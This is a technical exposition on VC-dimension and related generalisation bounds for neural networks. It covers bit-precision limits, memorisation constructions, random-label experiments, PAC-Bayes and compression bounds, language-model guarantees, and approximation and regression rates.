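A network in a computer has weights of finite precision. If each of its W parameters has b bits and the architecture is fixed, there are at most 2^(bW) settings, and so at most that many functions. Shattering V points takes 2^V different functions, so

V ≤ bW.

This holds for any activation and depth, even if the computer rounds intermediate results, as long as it always rounds them the same way. The table compares it with the explicit bound from the layerwise count, which is of order WL log W.

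| Network | Bound for any precision | Bound for 16 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 parameters, 2 layers | 115 | 144 |
| 1,266 parameters, 23 layers | 452,000 | 20,256 |
| 21,401 parameters, 4 layers | 893,000 | 342,416 |
| 92,101 parameters, 11 layers | 11 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 million parameters, 103 layers | 2.8 billion | 16 million |

The bit count gives the smaller bound roughly when b is below L·log₂ W. At 16 bits per parameter, this is true of nearly every network in use. With two inputs and one hidden layer, the bit count gives the smaller bound when there are eight or more hidden units. For the network with 21,401 parameters, the layerwise bound is smaller only if each parameter has at least 42 bits.

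The sample size falls by more than the VC dimension does, because a finite class does not need the ghost-sample argument. For the network with 21,401 parameters, the bound for finite classes requires about 47 million examples to guarantee, with probability 99%, that every training error is within 0.05 of the true error. The ghost-sample inequality with a VC dimension of 893,000 requires about 35 billion. Even 47 million is more than 2,000 examples per parameter, so limited precision does not explain how networks can learn from fewer examples than they have parameters.

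The storage construction of Bartlett and colleagues shows that deep networks can nearly reach the limit given by counting bits. The best version in the previous section needed 160 digits per stored weight. With 16 digits, read four at a time, a network with 23 layers and a million parameters uses 998,934 of them to store labels and shatters 15.98 million points, close to the limit of 16 million. The other weights are the same for every labelling, although the largest, 2¹⁸, is outside the range of the usual 16-bit floating-point format. Beyond this point, more depth cannot add much capacity unless the weights also get more digits.

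If training can also choose which units to connect, describing the network takes bits for the connections as well as the weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, allow 2·log₂ U bits per weight to identify the two units it connects, which leads to a bound of order W(b + log W). With 3,000 units, this adds about 23 bits per weight, more than the 16 bits that a 16-bit weight takes.

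### Fitting n points with about √n parameters

Memorisation, the task that Yang and Yang study, is harder than shattering because the network has to fit every set of n points, perhaps with some condition on their spacing. Since the VC dimension is at most of order W², shattering even one set of n points takes at least on the order of √n parameters. Vardi and colleagues proved that that many are nearly enough for all sets whose points are not too close together. Their networks have 12 units per layer and on the order of √(n log n) parameters, if the number of inputs is fixed and the number of classes and the inverse of the smallest distance between points grow no faster than a power of n.

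1. The first unit projects the points onto a line. Some direction keeps all of them apart, and after scaling, their whole-number parts differ by at least 2.
2. The network divides the line into about √(n log n) intervals with about √(n/log n) points each. For each interval it stores two long numbers. One contains the whole-number parts of all points in the interval, written one after another in binary, and the other contains their labels in the same order. Given an input, the network looks up the two numbers for its interval.
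3. The remaining layers read the first number entry by entry and compare each entry with the input. When they find a match, they output the corresponding label from the second number.

All intervals share the layers in step 3, so the number of parameters is proportional to the number of intervals plus the number of digits per interval, not to their product.

The network needs a depth of order √(n log n) and about as many digits in each stored number. A million points in a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, at least 0.01 apart, are divided into about 4,500 intervals of 224 points each. Storing one point's position takes 53 bits, so each interval needs a number of nearly 12,000 bits. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training could find such a network.

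The long numbers are unavoidable, because fitting n points with two classes takes at least n bits in total. A 16-bit network with a fixed architecture therefore needs at least 62,500 parameters for a million points. For b-bit weights, with b up to about √n, Vardi and colleagues construct networks with on the order of n/b parameters, up to logarithmic factors. They split the data into groups of b² points, build a small network for each group that outputs zero on all other points, and connect these networks one after another. If depth is limited to L layers, they place such networks side by side and use on the order of n/L parameters. Up to logarithmic factors, the two results match the lower bounds from the bit count and the VC dimension, respectively.

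### Points that are too close together

Memorisation takes many more parameters when there is no condition on the spacing of the points. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network that can fit every set of n distinct points needs at least (n − 1)/2 parameters. A number proportional to n is enough, because a network can project the points onto a line and fit the labels with a function made of n straight pieces. Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, determined how close the points have to be for the required number of parameters to grow in proportion to n. If they may be as close as e^(−cn), for a certain constant c, a ReLU network needs at least n/6 parameters.

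The proof places T evenly spaced points on a line and groups them into T/2 neighbouring pairs. It then chooses any n/2 of these pairs and labels one point in each 1 and the other 0. A network that fits these labels has to change sign inside every chosen pair. But the output of a given architecture can change sign only a limited number of times along the line, however large T is, so one labelling of the whole line can fit only a limited number of choices. Since there are on the order of T^(n/2) choices, the architecture must produce on the order of that many labellings. By Warren's bound, it can produce at most on the order of T^W. When T is exponential in n, the remaining factors are small enough to give W ≥ n/6.

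At any fixed precision, inputs cannot be that close together once n is large, so the result matters mainly as a limit on the storage method. Yang and Yang's fixed-width networks use on the order of √(n·log(1/δ)) parameters for two classes, where δ is the smallest distance between points. This rises from about √n for ordinary spacing to n for exponentially small spacing. Networks may need fewer parameters at intermediate spacings, because Yang and Yang's lower bound for fixed width stays near √n until the spacing is exponentially small.

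## Random labels and the dispute over what explains generalisation

Theorems on memorisation show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether it does in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

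The table gives their results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
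| Three hidden layers of 512 ReLUs | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 ReLUs | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

Random labels have no connection with the images, so a network trained on them should do no better on the test images, on average, than the 10% accuracy of guessing. The networks still fitted all or nearly all of the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. They also fitted images made of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted those too, and the test error rose steadily with their share. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, although the training settings had not been adjusted for this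 task.

Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation, which had commonly been thought to keep large networks from memorising, helps only a little. Weight decay raised the test accuracy of the small Inception network from 85.75% to 86.03%. On ImageNet, the larger network still fitted 91% of the random labels even with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The small AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

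### What the VC bound says about these networks

The small Inception network has a gap between training and test accuracy of 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 points with the true labels. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has the same value in both cases. It must allow a gap of about 90 points to hold for random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap is 14 points with the true labels.

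The VC bound is of this kind, and its actual value is far worse. The network with three hidden layers has 2,352 inputs, because Zhang and colleagues cropped the images to 28 × 28 pixels with three colours. The VC dimension concerns two classes, so we replace the ten output units with one, which leaves 1,730,561 parameters. The sum over layers of the number of parameters up to each layer is S = 6,132,737, so the effective depth is 3.54, and R is 3,076. By the explicit bound of Bartlett and colleagues, the VC dimension is then at most about 116 million, or 2,300 times the number of training images. With that value, the ghost-sample inequality requires about 4.5 trillion images to bring every training error within 0.05 of the true error.

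The true VC dimension could be much smaller than 116 million, but the random-label results show that it is still too large to give a useful bound. Zhang and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to two classes. Suppose that the network can fit at least half of all two-class labellings of the 50,000 images. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, its VC dimension is then at least 25,000. The growth function at 50,000 points is at least 2⁴⁹⁹⁹⁹, so the ghost-sample bound exceeds 1 for every ε up to 1, even with a sharper estimate of the VC dimension.

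The VC bound still holds for both the random and the true labels, and it is tight in the worst case, up to constants. The experiments refute only the assumption that it predicts how well a network does on natural data. Zhao likewise notes that a uniform convergence bound may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly. The debate since 2016 has been about what predicts performance in practice, and whether uniform convergence can be part of the answer.

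### Restricting the class to what training finds

A uniform convergence bound only needs to cover the functions that training returns, not every function that the architecture can compute. The norm bounds of the previous section are attempts to describe these functions. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that even a bound restricted to them may fail to explain generalisation.

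Nagarajan and Kolter first trained networks of depth five and width 1,024 on different-sized subsets of MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, but the weights grew so much with n that the spectral norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the training set therefore reduced the test error by about a quarter and increased the bound by at least 60%. The bounds scaled better with n when each update used a larger batch of examples.

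Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed cases in which uniform convergence provably fails, the simplest of which uses a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is a fixed vector for one class and its negative for the other. The noise consists of many independent Gaussian coordinates, scaled so that their squares add up to about 32. Training takes one gradient step from zero, so the weights are the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). Suppose there are 1,000 times as many noise coordinates as training examples.

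- On a new input, the signal contributes 4 in the correct direction. The noise in the input has nothing to do with the noise in the weights, so together they usually contribute about 1 in either direction. The classifier is wrong on fewer than one new input in 20,000.
- On a training input, the noise matches a term in the weights and contributes a further 32 in the correct direction, so the output is about 36.
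- If we flip the sign of the noise in a training input, those 32 count against the correct label. The output is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier is wrong. The same happens for every training input, so the classifier mislabels the entire flipped training set.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped training set is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound need not hold on a share δ of all training sets, but the excluded sets must be the same for every function. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all training sets the bound holds on both the set and its flipped version. The classifier trained on the original set has a true error close to 0 but an error of 1 on the flipped set, so any bound that holds on both sets must be close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, nearly all of which predict almost perfectly.

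Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. They trained it to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when they moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network mislabelled all the moved points. They suggest that the network's decision boundary is simple on a large scale, with tiny distortions around the training points that rarely affect new inputs.

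The argument applies to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be below or above the true error. On the flipped set, the training error is far above the true error, but explaining good predictions only requires ruling out a training error far below it. The argument might therefore not apply to a purely one-sided bound, though Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing techniques do not provide one. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

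Their result is compatible with the theorem that a class is learnable on all distributions only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability on all distributions and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* that uniform convergence can still be useful when applied to a different predictor. They compare the learned classifier with a surrogate whose training error may be higher but which belongs to a class where uniform convergence holds. In the linear example, we could keep the signal weights and draw new noise weights at random. On new inputs, the surrogate has the same average error rate as the learned classifier. But its noise weights no longer depend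 on the training set, so its training error is a reliable estimate of its true error. This approach requires finding a suitable surrogate for each problem, and in real networks it is not obvious which part of the weights is noise.

### Comparing measures across thousands of networks

A measure of complexity could be useless as a numerical bound and still rank networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures rank networks. They varied seven choices, including width, depth, batch size and weight decay, with three options for each, and trained 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repetitions and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained every network to the same low loss, so that the networks differed mainly in test error.

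A complexity measure's score is an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts +1 if the network with the higher complexity also has the larger gap between training and test error, −1 if it has the smaller gap, and 0 if there is a tie. A good measure should score close to 1.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Bound on the VC dimension | −0.251 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 |
| Spectral norm bound | −0.537 |
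| Distance of the weights from their initial values | −0.263 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 |
| The true gap with a little random noise added | 0.714 |

The VC bound and the parameter count change only with depth and width, and both tended to be higher for networks with smaller generalisation gaps. Among networks that differed only in depth, both measures scored −0.909, which means that the deeper network nearly always had the smaller gap. The spectral norm bound did even worse, ranking about three pairs in four the wrong way round. The path norm, which combines the products of the weights along all paths through the network, did better. Versions of sharpness, which measures how small a change to the weights is enough to raise the training error noticeably, did best overall.

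A measure can have a positive score without capturing the cause of good predictions. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that ranked networks by depth, and otherwise at random, would score 0.362, almost as much as the path norm. They therefore also scored measures on networks that differed in only one choice, and averaged those scores over the choices. On this stricter test the path norm scored 0.311 and the depth measure 0.11.

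Averages can also hide failures in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 of these measures in many environments, each with its own changes to the training settings. Some measures were reliable in 90% of environments on one data set, but each measure, including those based on sharpness, had at least one environment where it always predicted the wrong direction. *Position* (2025) repeated such tests with three architectures and two image data sets, and judges many of the measures fragile.

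### Double descent

The negative scores for parameter counts fit a pattern that *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) named double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its test error first falls and then rises, as textbooks describe. The error peaks near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data, then falls again as more are added.

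Linear regression shows how this happens. In this example, there are 100 training examples with noisy labels and independent Gaussian inputs, and the regression uses the smallest weights when several sets of weights fit perfectly. The test error caused by label noise, as a multiple of the noise variance, depends on the number of parameters as follows.

| Parameters | 50 | 95 | 105 | 200 | 1,000 |
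|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from label noise | 1.02 | 24 | 25 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

With about 100 parameters, fitting the data leaves hardly any freedom, so the weights must become very large to match the noise. With 1,000 parameters, many weight settings fit perfectly, and the smallest one spreads the noise over many weights. The VC dimension of linear classifiers rises throughout this table, so it cannot explain the second fall.

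*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) showed that adding examples can also increase the test error if it moves a model of fixed size towards the peak. In deep networks the effect is easiest to see with artificial label noise. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it using networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels.

Double descent has limited practical importance, however. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it is not expected with ordinary precautions such as stopping training early, and it generally does not appear when developers scale up language models. The paper also warns that the parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity.

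### Bounds that reward short descriptions

The most successful replies use a theory that is nearly as old as the VC bound's application to learning. In the argument for finite classes, every function gets an equal share of the allowed failure probability δ. But the shares can be unequal. Suppose we give each function h a share P(h) of δ, fixed before we see the data, with all shares adding up to at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h satisfies

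true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A natural choice is to give more weight to functions with short descriptions. If a network's compressed file has C bits, in a format where no file is the beginning of another, we can set P(h) = 2^(−C), and ln(1/P(h)) becomes C·ln 2. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does this by rounding the parameters, compressing them with the standard program Brotli and counting the bits. This term is small whenever the trained network has a short file, even if the class contains functions that fit any labels.

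For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points with probability 95% requires a network that fits in a file of about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. The network with three hidden layers takes up 28 million bits at 16 bits per parameter, which gives a useless bound of 1,390%. These bounds are informative only if the network is compressed drastically, for example by training it along only a few directions in the space of all weights.

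Compression cannot give a useful bound for a network that fits random labels. Specifying 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits on average, so the description of a network that fits them all must be at least that long on average. The bound on the error rate is then at least 107%, which correctly guarantees nothing. Unlike the VC bound, this bound can therefore distinguish a network that has learned from one that has only memorised.

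PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, apply the same idea to a distribution of networks instead of a single one. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes a measure of how far this distribution is from one fixed in advance. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, we don't need to specify the weights precisely, so the term is smaller. This is one reason sharpness might matter.

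Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an informative bound of this kind in 2017, for a small network on MNIST with random noise in its weights. By 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a bound of 8.78% for a convolutional network with 4.2 million parameters, where a standard PAC-Bayes bound on the weights gives 946.8%. The new bound is informative, but it is still more than ten times the network's test error of 0.82%.

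*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the VC bound for fully connected networks and replaces the width of each layer with the effective rank of the features it has learned, so the complexity is a property of the trained network instead of the architecture. The result also has no explicit factor for depth.

### Guarantees for language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the actual next token. Early bounds on this loss treated each document as one example, because tokens within a document depend on each other. There are far fewer documents than parameters, so the models had to be compressed more than a hundredfold for the bounds to be informative, which made them perform poorly. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger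 Language Models* (2024) counts tokens as examples instead and gives informative bounds for compressed models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved these bounds for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. The main quantity is the number of bits in the weights, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the number of training tokens. With 3 bits per parameter, it is 3 × 0.69/20, or about 0.1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this leads to a gap of at most about 1.8 between training loss and expected loss:

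- about 1.2 comes from the description length, multiplied by the loss of a uniform guess, which is about 11;
- about 0.5 comes from mixing in a small share of uniform guessing, which keeps a single surprising token from causing an unlimited loss;
- about 0.1 comes from the error of rounding the weights and from the variation of the loss between tokens.

The training loss is around 2, so the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8. A model with a loss of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 7 equally likely tokens, and a model with a loss of 3.8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 45, out of 50,000 possible tokens.

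In experiments that kept the ratio of parameters to tokens fixed, larger models had less variation in their loss, rounding degraded them less, and the bound became tighter. VC bounds, in contrast, exceed the trivial value whenever the VC dimension is larger than the number of tokens, regardless of that ratio.

The bound of Finzi and colleagues applies to predicting the next token after a context from the training data. It does not directly cover whole texts that a model writes, or their quality. Other recent guarantees are barely better than guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives a bound of 14.84 bits per token for the small language model GPT-2, whereas a uniform guess has a loss of 15.62 bits and the model's measured loss is 7.37 bits. With less data for calibration, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and is uninformative.

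### Has the theory explained it already?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. He agrees that the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain how large networks behave, but thinks PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds do, and that these bounds were available long before the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

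Wilson's main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the power of x. It can fit pure noise, but when the data follow a simple curve it uses mostly the low powers and predicts well. He calls this preference for some functions over others a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard limit on which functions the class contains. He also points to Gaussian processes, a much older method, which fit randomly altered CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predict reasonably well. Double descent was known in simple models by 1989. In the second descent, larger networks tend to be more compressible.

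One difficulty with this view is that many of these bounds apply to a compressed or rounded network, not to the original, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) objects. For example, a bound for a version of the language model LLaMA 2 with 2 bits per parameter need not hold for the model that its developers trained. This matters less if people use the compressed version. But in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noise weights gives a classifier with an excellent bound, and no uniform convergence argument can transfer that bound back to the original. They also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds on the original are nearly trivial in this example.

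The other difficulty is that these bounds do not explain why training on natural data produces compressible networks. They show only that a network with low training error and a short description must predict well. Wilson suggests that in larger networks, the weight settings that generalise well make up a greater share of all settings that fit the data. In support, he cites an experiment in which networks with randomly drawn weights, kept only if they fit the training data, predicted about as well as trained ones. But he describes the reason for the stronger bias towards such settings in larger models as an open question. Finzi and colleagues likewise say that their analysis of training curves gives evidence that a model's complexity is low, but does not explain why. Until someone can predict compressibility before training, these bounds can be calculated only afterwards, so they cannot guide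 the choice of network.

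## Choosing network size from sample size

A network fitted to noisy data cannot come close to the underlying function if it is too small, and it fits the noise if it is too large. VC bounds limit both errors and can be computed before training. They are too loose to give the best network size, but they show how that size and the error change as the sample size grows.

### How close a network of a given size can come

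Suppose the unknown function has q inputs between 0 and 1 and smoothness s, meaning that all its partial derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in absolute value. An architecture approximates the class of such functions to within ε if, for each function in the class, some choice of weights keeps the network's output within ε of the function at every input. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) shows that such an architecture must shatter a large set of points.

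1. Place a grid of m^q points in the cube, at least 1/m apart.
2. Take a smooth bump that has height 1 at its centre and is zero beyond a distance of 1/2. Make it m times narrower, so that bumps on different grid points do not overlap. This multiplies its derivatives of order s by m^s, so the height may be at most c/m^s, for some constant c, if the bump is to stay in the class.
3. For any labelling of the grid, put a bump of this height on every point labelled 1 and none on the others. The resulting function has smoothness s.
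4. If the architecture approximates all these functions to within a third of the bump height, its output is at least two thirds of the height at the points labelled 1 and at most one third at the others. Lowering the output bias by half the height turns the sign of the output into the label. The architecture therefore shatters all m^q points.

With ε = c/(3m^s), the number of points is of order ε^(−q/s). Since the VC dimension is O(WL log W), we get

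WL log W ≥ c′·ε^(−q/s)

for another constant c′. Yarotsky's first version used older VC bounds, of order W² and L²W log W. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, put in the sharper one.

The case s = 1 consists of Lipschitz functions, whose values at two inputs differ by no more than the distance between the inputs. Cones can serve as bumps in this case. For ε = 0.01, cones of height 1/48 fit on a grid with 25 points per side, which has 625 points for two inputs and about 95 trillion for ten. A network with 16-bit parameters can shatter at most 16 points per parameter, so it needs at least about 6 trillion parameters for ten inputs. This exponential growth in network size with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality.

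The argument requires a small error at every grid point, but regression only needs a small error on average over the inputs. Achour and colleagues showed that, up to logarithms, smooth functions are no easier to approximate on average. They count functions instead of points, using a set of functions in the class that are more than 3ε apart on average. The logarithm of the size of this set is of order ε^(−q/s). If each function in the set has a network within ε of it, then equally many networks are at least ε apart. A theorem of Shahar Mendelson limits the logarithm of the number of such networks to order P·log²(P/ε), where P is the pseudodimension and the outputs are bounded.

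*Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie, 2026) applies Yarotsky's lower bound to networks of fixed depth in which each unit averages its inputs, with weights kept below a fixed limit so that no small group of units can dominate. Every such network, however wide, is close to one of bounded size. The lower bound implies that networks of bounded size cannot approximate all Lipschitz functions arbitrarily well, so under some conditions on the number of inputs, extra width eventually stops helping.

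### Networks that reach the limit

Yarotsky's first paper also contains a construction that is nearly optimal for networks of moderate depth. It divides the cube into cells, approximates the function near each grid point by a Taylor polynomial, and blends neighbouring polynomials together. This requires multiplication, which ReLU networks can only approximate. Let g be the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying g repeatedly doubles the number of teeth each time, and

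x² ≈ x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − g(g(g(x)))/64 − …

Ten tent terms approximate x² with an error of less than one in four million. The network can then approximate products from squares, using xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. The whole network has depth of order log(1/ε) and a parameter count of order ε^(−q/s)·log(1/ε).

Much deeper networks need fewer parameters to reach the same error. At fixed depth, the lower bound on the error is W^(−s/q) up to logarithms, but it falls to W^(−2s/q) if L is proportional to W. For Lipschitz functions, Yarotsky reached the second rate with fully connected networks of constant width 2q + 10. The construction first interpolates the function on a coarse grid. It then chooses the best correction for each patch of the grid from a finite list of shapes, and stores that choice in the digits of a single weight. With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 1,000 times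 as many parameters at fixed depth, but only 32 times as many in these narrow networks. Their depth also grows 32-fold, so WL grows about 1,000-fold in both cases.

The stored weights cannot depend continuously on the function, because a 1989 theorem by Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli rules out any rate better than W^(−1/q) when they do. In Yarotsky's construction, a tiny change in the function can alter which shape is best, and the stored weight then jumps.

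Later constructions cover smoother functions and any combination of width N and depth L. In 2021, Jianfeng Lu, Zuowei Shen, Haizhao Yang and Shijun Zhang reached an error of order (NL)^(−2s/q) for whole-number s, with networks that were wider and deeper than N and L by logarithmic factors. In October 2026, Nagler removed these factors and improved the error to

(N²L² log N)^(−s/q),

with no weight larger than 1. This is the exact order, even if the weights may grow as a power of the width. For weights of any size, the VC bound gives the same limit as long as the depth is at most a power of the width. Whether huge weights help in even deeper networks is an open question.

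Nagler's improvement comes from storing the Taylor coefficients for each grid cell in fewer digits. The network has room for about N²L² log N digits. If it stored each coefficient separately, a finer grid would need more digits per coefficient. Nagler's networks instead store repeated differences between neighbouring coefficients. For example, the values 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 of x² have differences 1, 3, 5, 7, and the differences of those are all 2. For a smooth function, the repeated differences are so small that each fits into one digit from a fixed range. The network adds them up to recover the coefficients.

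### From network size to prediction error

In regression, each of the n examples consists of an input x and a value y = f₀(x) + noise. Least squares chooses the network f whose outputs have the smallest average squared difference from the observed values. We want the squared error of f, the average of (f(x) − f₀(x))² over new inputs, to be small. The pseudodimension leads to a bound on this error.

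1. The pseudodimension P of the architecture is at most of order WL log W.
2. Clip the outputs to the range from −B to B. By the counterpart to the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a finite list of value patterns then comes within ε of every network on the n inputs. The length of the shortest such list is the covering number. For ε = 1/n, its logarithm is at most of order P log n.
3. Treat the list as a finite class of M functions. If a function f has squared error D, its average squared difference from the data exceeds that of f₀ by D on average. This excess fluctuates by about √(D/n), and by about √(D·log M/n) for the luckiest of M such functions. A function can therefore look better than f₀ only if D is at most of order (log M)/n.
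4. If no network equals f₀, add the squared approximation error.

The squared error is therefore at most of order

(WL log W)(log n)/n + (approximation error)².

In classification, the corresponding term was of order √(V/n) in the general case. The term here falls faster because functions close to f₀ also have small fluctuations, an argument statisticians call localisation.

Now write K for the product WL, and ignore constants and logarithms. The first term is K/n. With the best constructions, the second is K^(−2s/q). The two are equal when

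K = n^(q/(2s+q)), and the squared error is then of order n^(−2s/(2s+q)).

For a function with smoothness s = 2 and q = 10 inputs, the best K is of order n^(5/7) and the error is of order n^(−2/7). The table shows the balance for a million examples, with all constants set to 1.

| K = WL | Error from noise, K/n | Squared approximation error, K^(−0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
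| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 19,300 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 1.004 |

The total changes little between 10,000 and 19,300, so the exact choice is not critical. With ten times as much data, K should be about five times as large, and the error falls to 52% of its previous value. Halving the error requires 2^3.5, or about 11, times as much data.

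The true constants are much larger than 1. For the 21,401-parameter network in the upper bound section, the explicit VC bound is about ten times WL, and the regression proofs add further constants. The formula is therefore useful for resizing a working network when more data arrive, but not for choosing the initial size. It also does not explain why networks with many more parameters than examples often predict well.

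Extra depth does not reduce the error, because the capacity to fit noise and the power to approximate f₀ both grow with the product WL. With the constants set to 1, the balanced network for a million examples could have 19,300 parameters in a fixed number of layers, or about 140 parameters in about 140 layers. The deeper network has fewer parameters but needs just as many examples. But some depth is necessary for very smooth functions. Yarotsky proved that a ReLU network with L layers needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2(L−1))) units to approximate any smooth function that is not linear, because the network's graph has only a limited number of straight pieces. With one hidden layer, even x² takes on the order of ε^(−1/2) units.

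Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no other method has a better rate for this class. To see why, suppose that f₀ consists of bumps from the approximation argument, placed on some of K grid points, each with a height of about K^(−s/q). About n/K examples fall in each grid cell, so noise causes an error of about √(K/n) in the average value there. When K is n^(q/(2s+q)), this error is as large as the bumps, so no method can reliably detect which bumps are present. The resulting squared error is of order K^(−2s/q), the same as for the best network.

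The number of inputs therefore limits every method. Halving the squared error takes 2^(1+q/(2s)) times as much data, and the table shows this factor.

| Inputs, q | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 64 | 11 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 67 million | 2,048 |

### Who proved which version

*Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) proved the rate, up to a factor of log³ n, without using the pseudodimension. The networks have depth of order log n and weights between −1 and 1, most of which are zero. If k weights are nonzero, a direct count of such networks gives an error from noise of order (kL log k)/n, plus smaller logarithmic terms. This has the same form as the VC bound, with k in place of W. The network can have more potential connections than examples if k is small enough.

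Schmidt-Hieber also showed that a network in this class attains the rate, up to logarithms, only if its training error is nearly the smallest possible. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent finds such a network, and ordinary training does not limit the number of nonzero weights as this class does.

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, put no limit on the weights and used localisation with the pseudodimension. Their theorem covers logistic regression as well as least squares, but for fully connected networks it gives only the slower rate n^(−s/(s+q)), up to logarithms. Yarotsky's network for smooth functions has few connections per unit. Putting its U units into a fully connected network can raise the number of parameters to order U² without reducing the approximation error of about U^(−s/q). Balancing U²/n against U^(−2s/q)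 gives the slower rate. With s = 2 and q = 10, halving the squared error takes 64 times as much data instead of 11 times.

The slower rate is still fast enough for their purpose. Economists often use a fitted function as an intermediate step, for example to estimate the average effect of a treatment. The usual confidence intervals for that effect are valid if the squared error of the fitted function falls faster than n^(−1/2), which requires s > q at the slower rate and s > q/2 at the optimal rate. Both conditions are demanding. Farrell and colleagues analysed a catalogue mailing to about 300,000 consumers with 150 recorded characteristics, for which their condition, taken literally, would require more than 150 derivatives.

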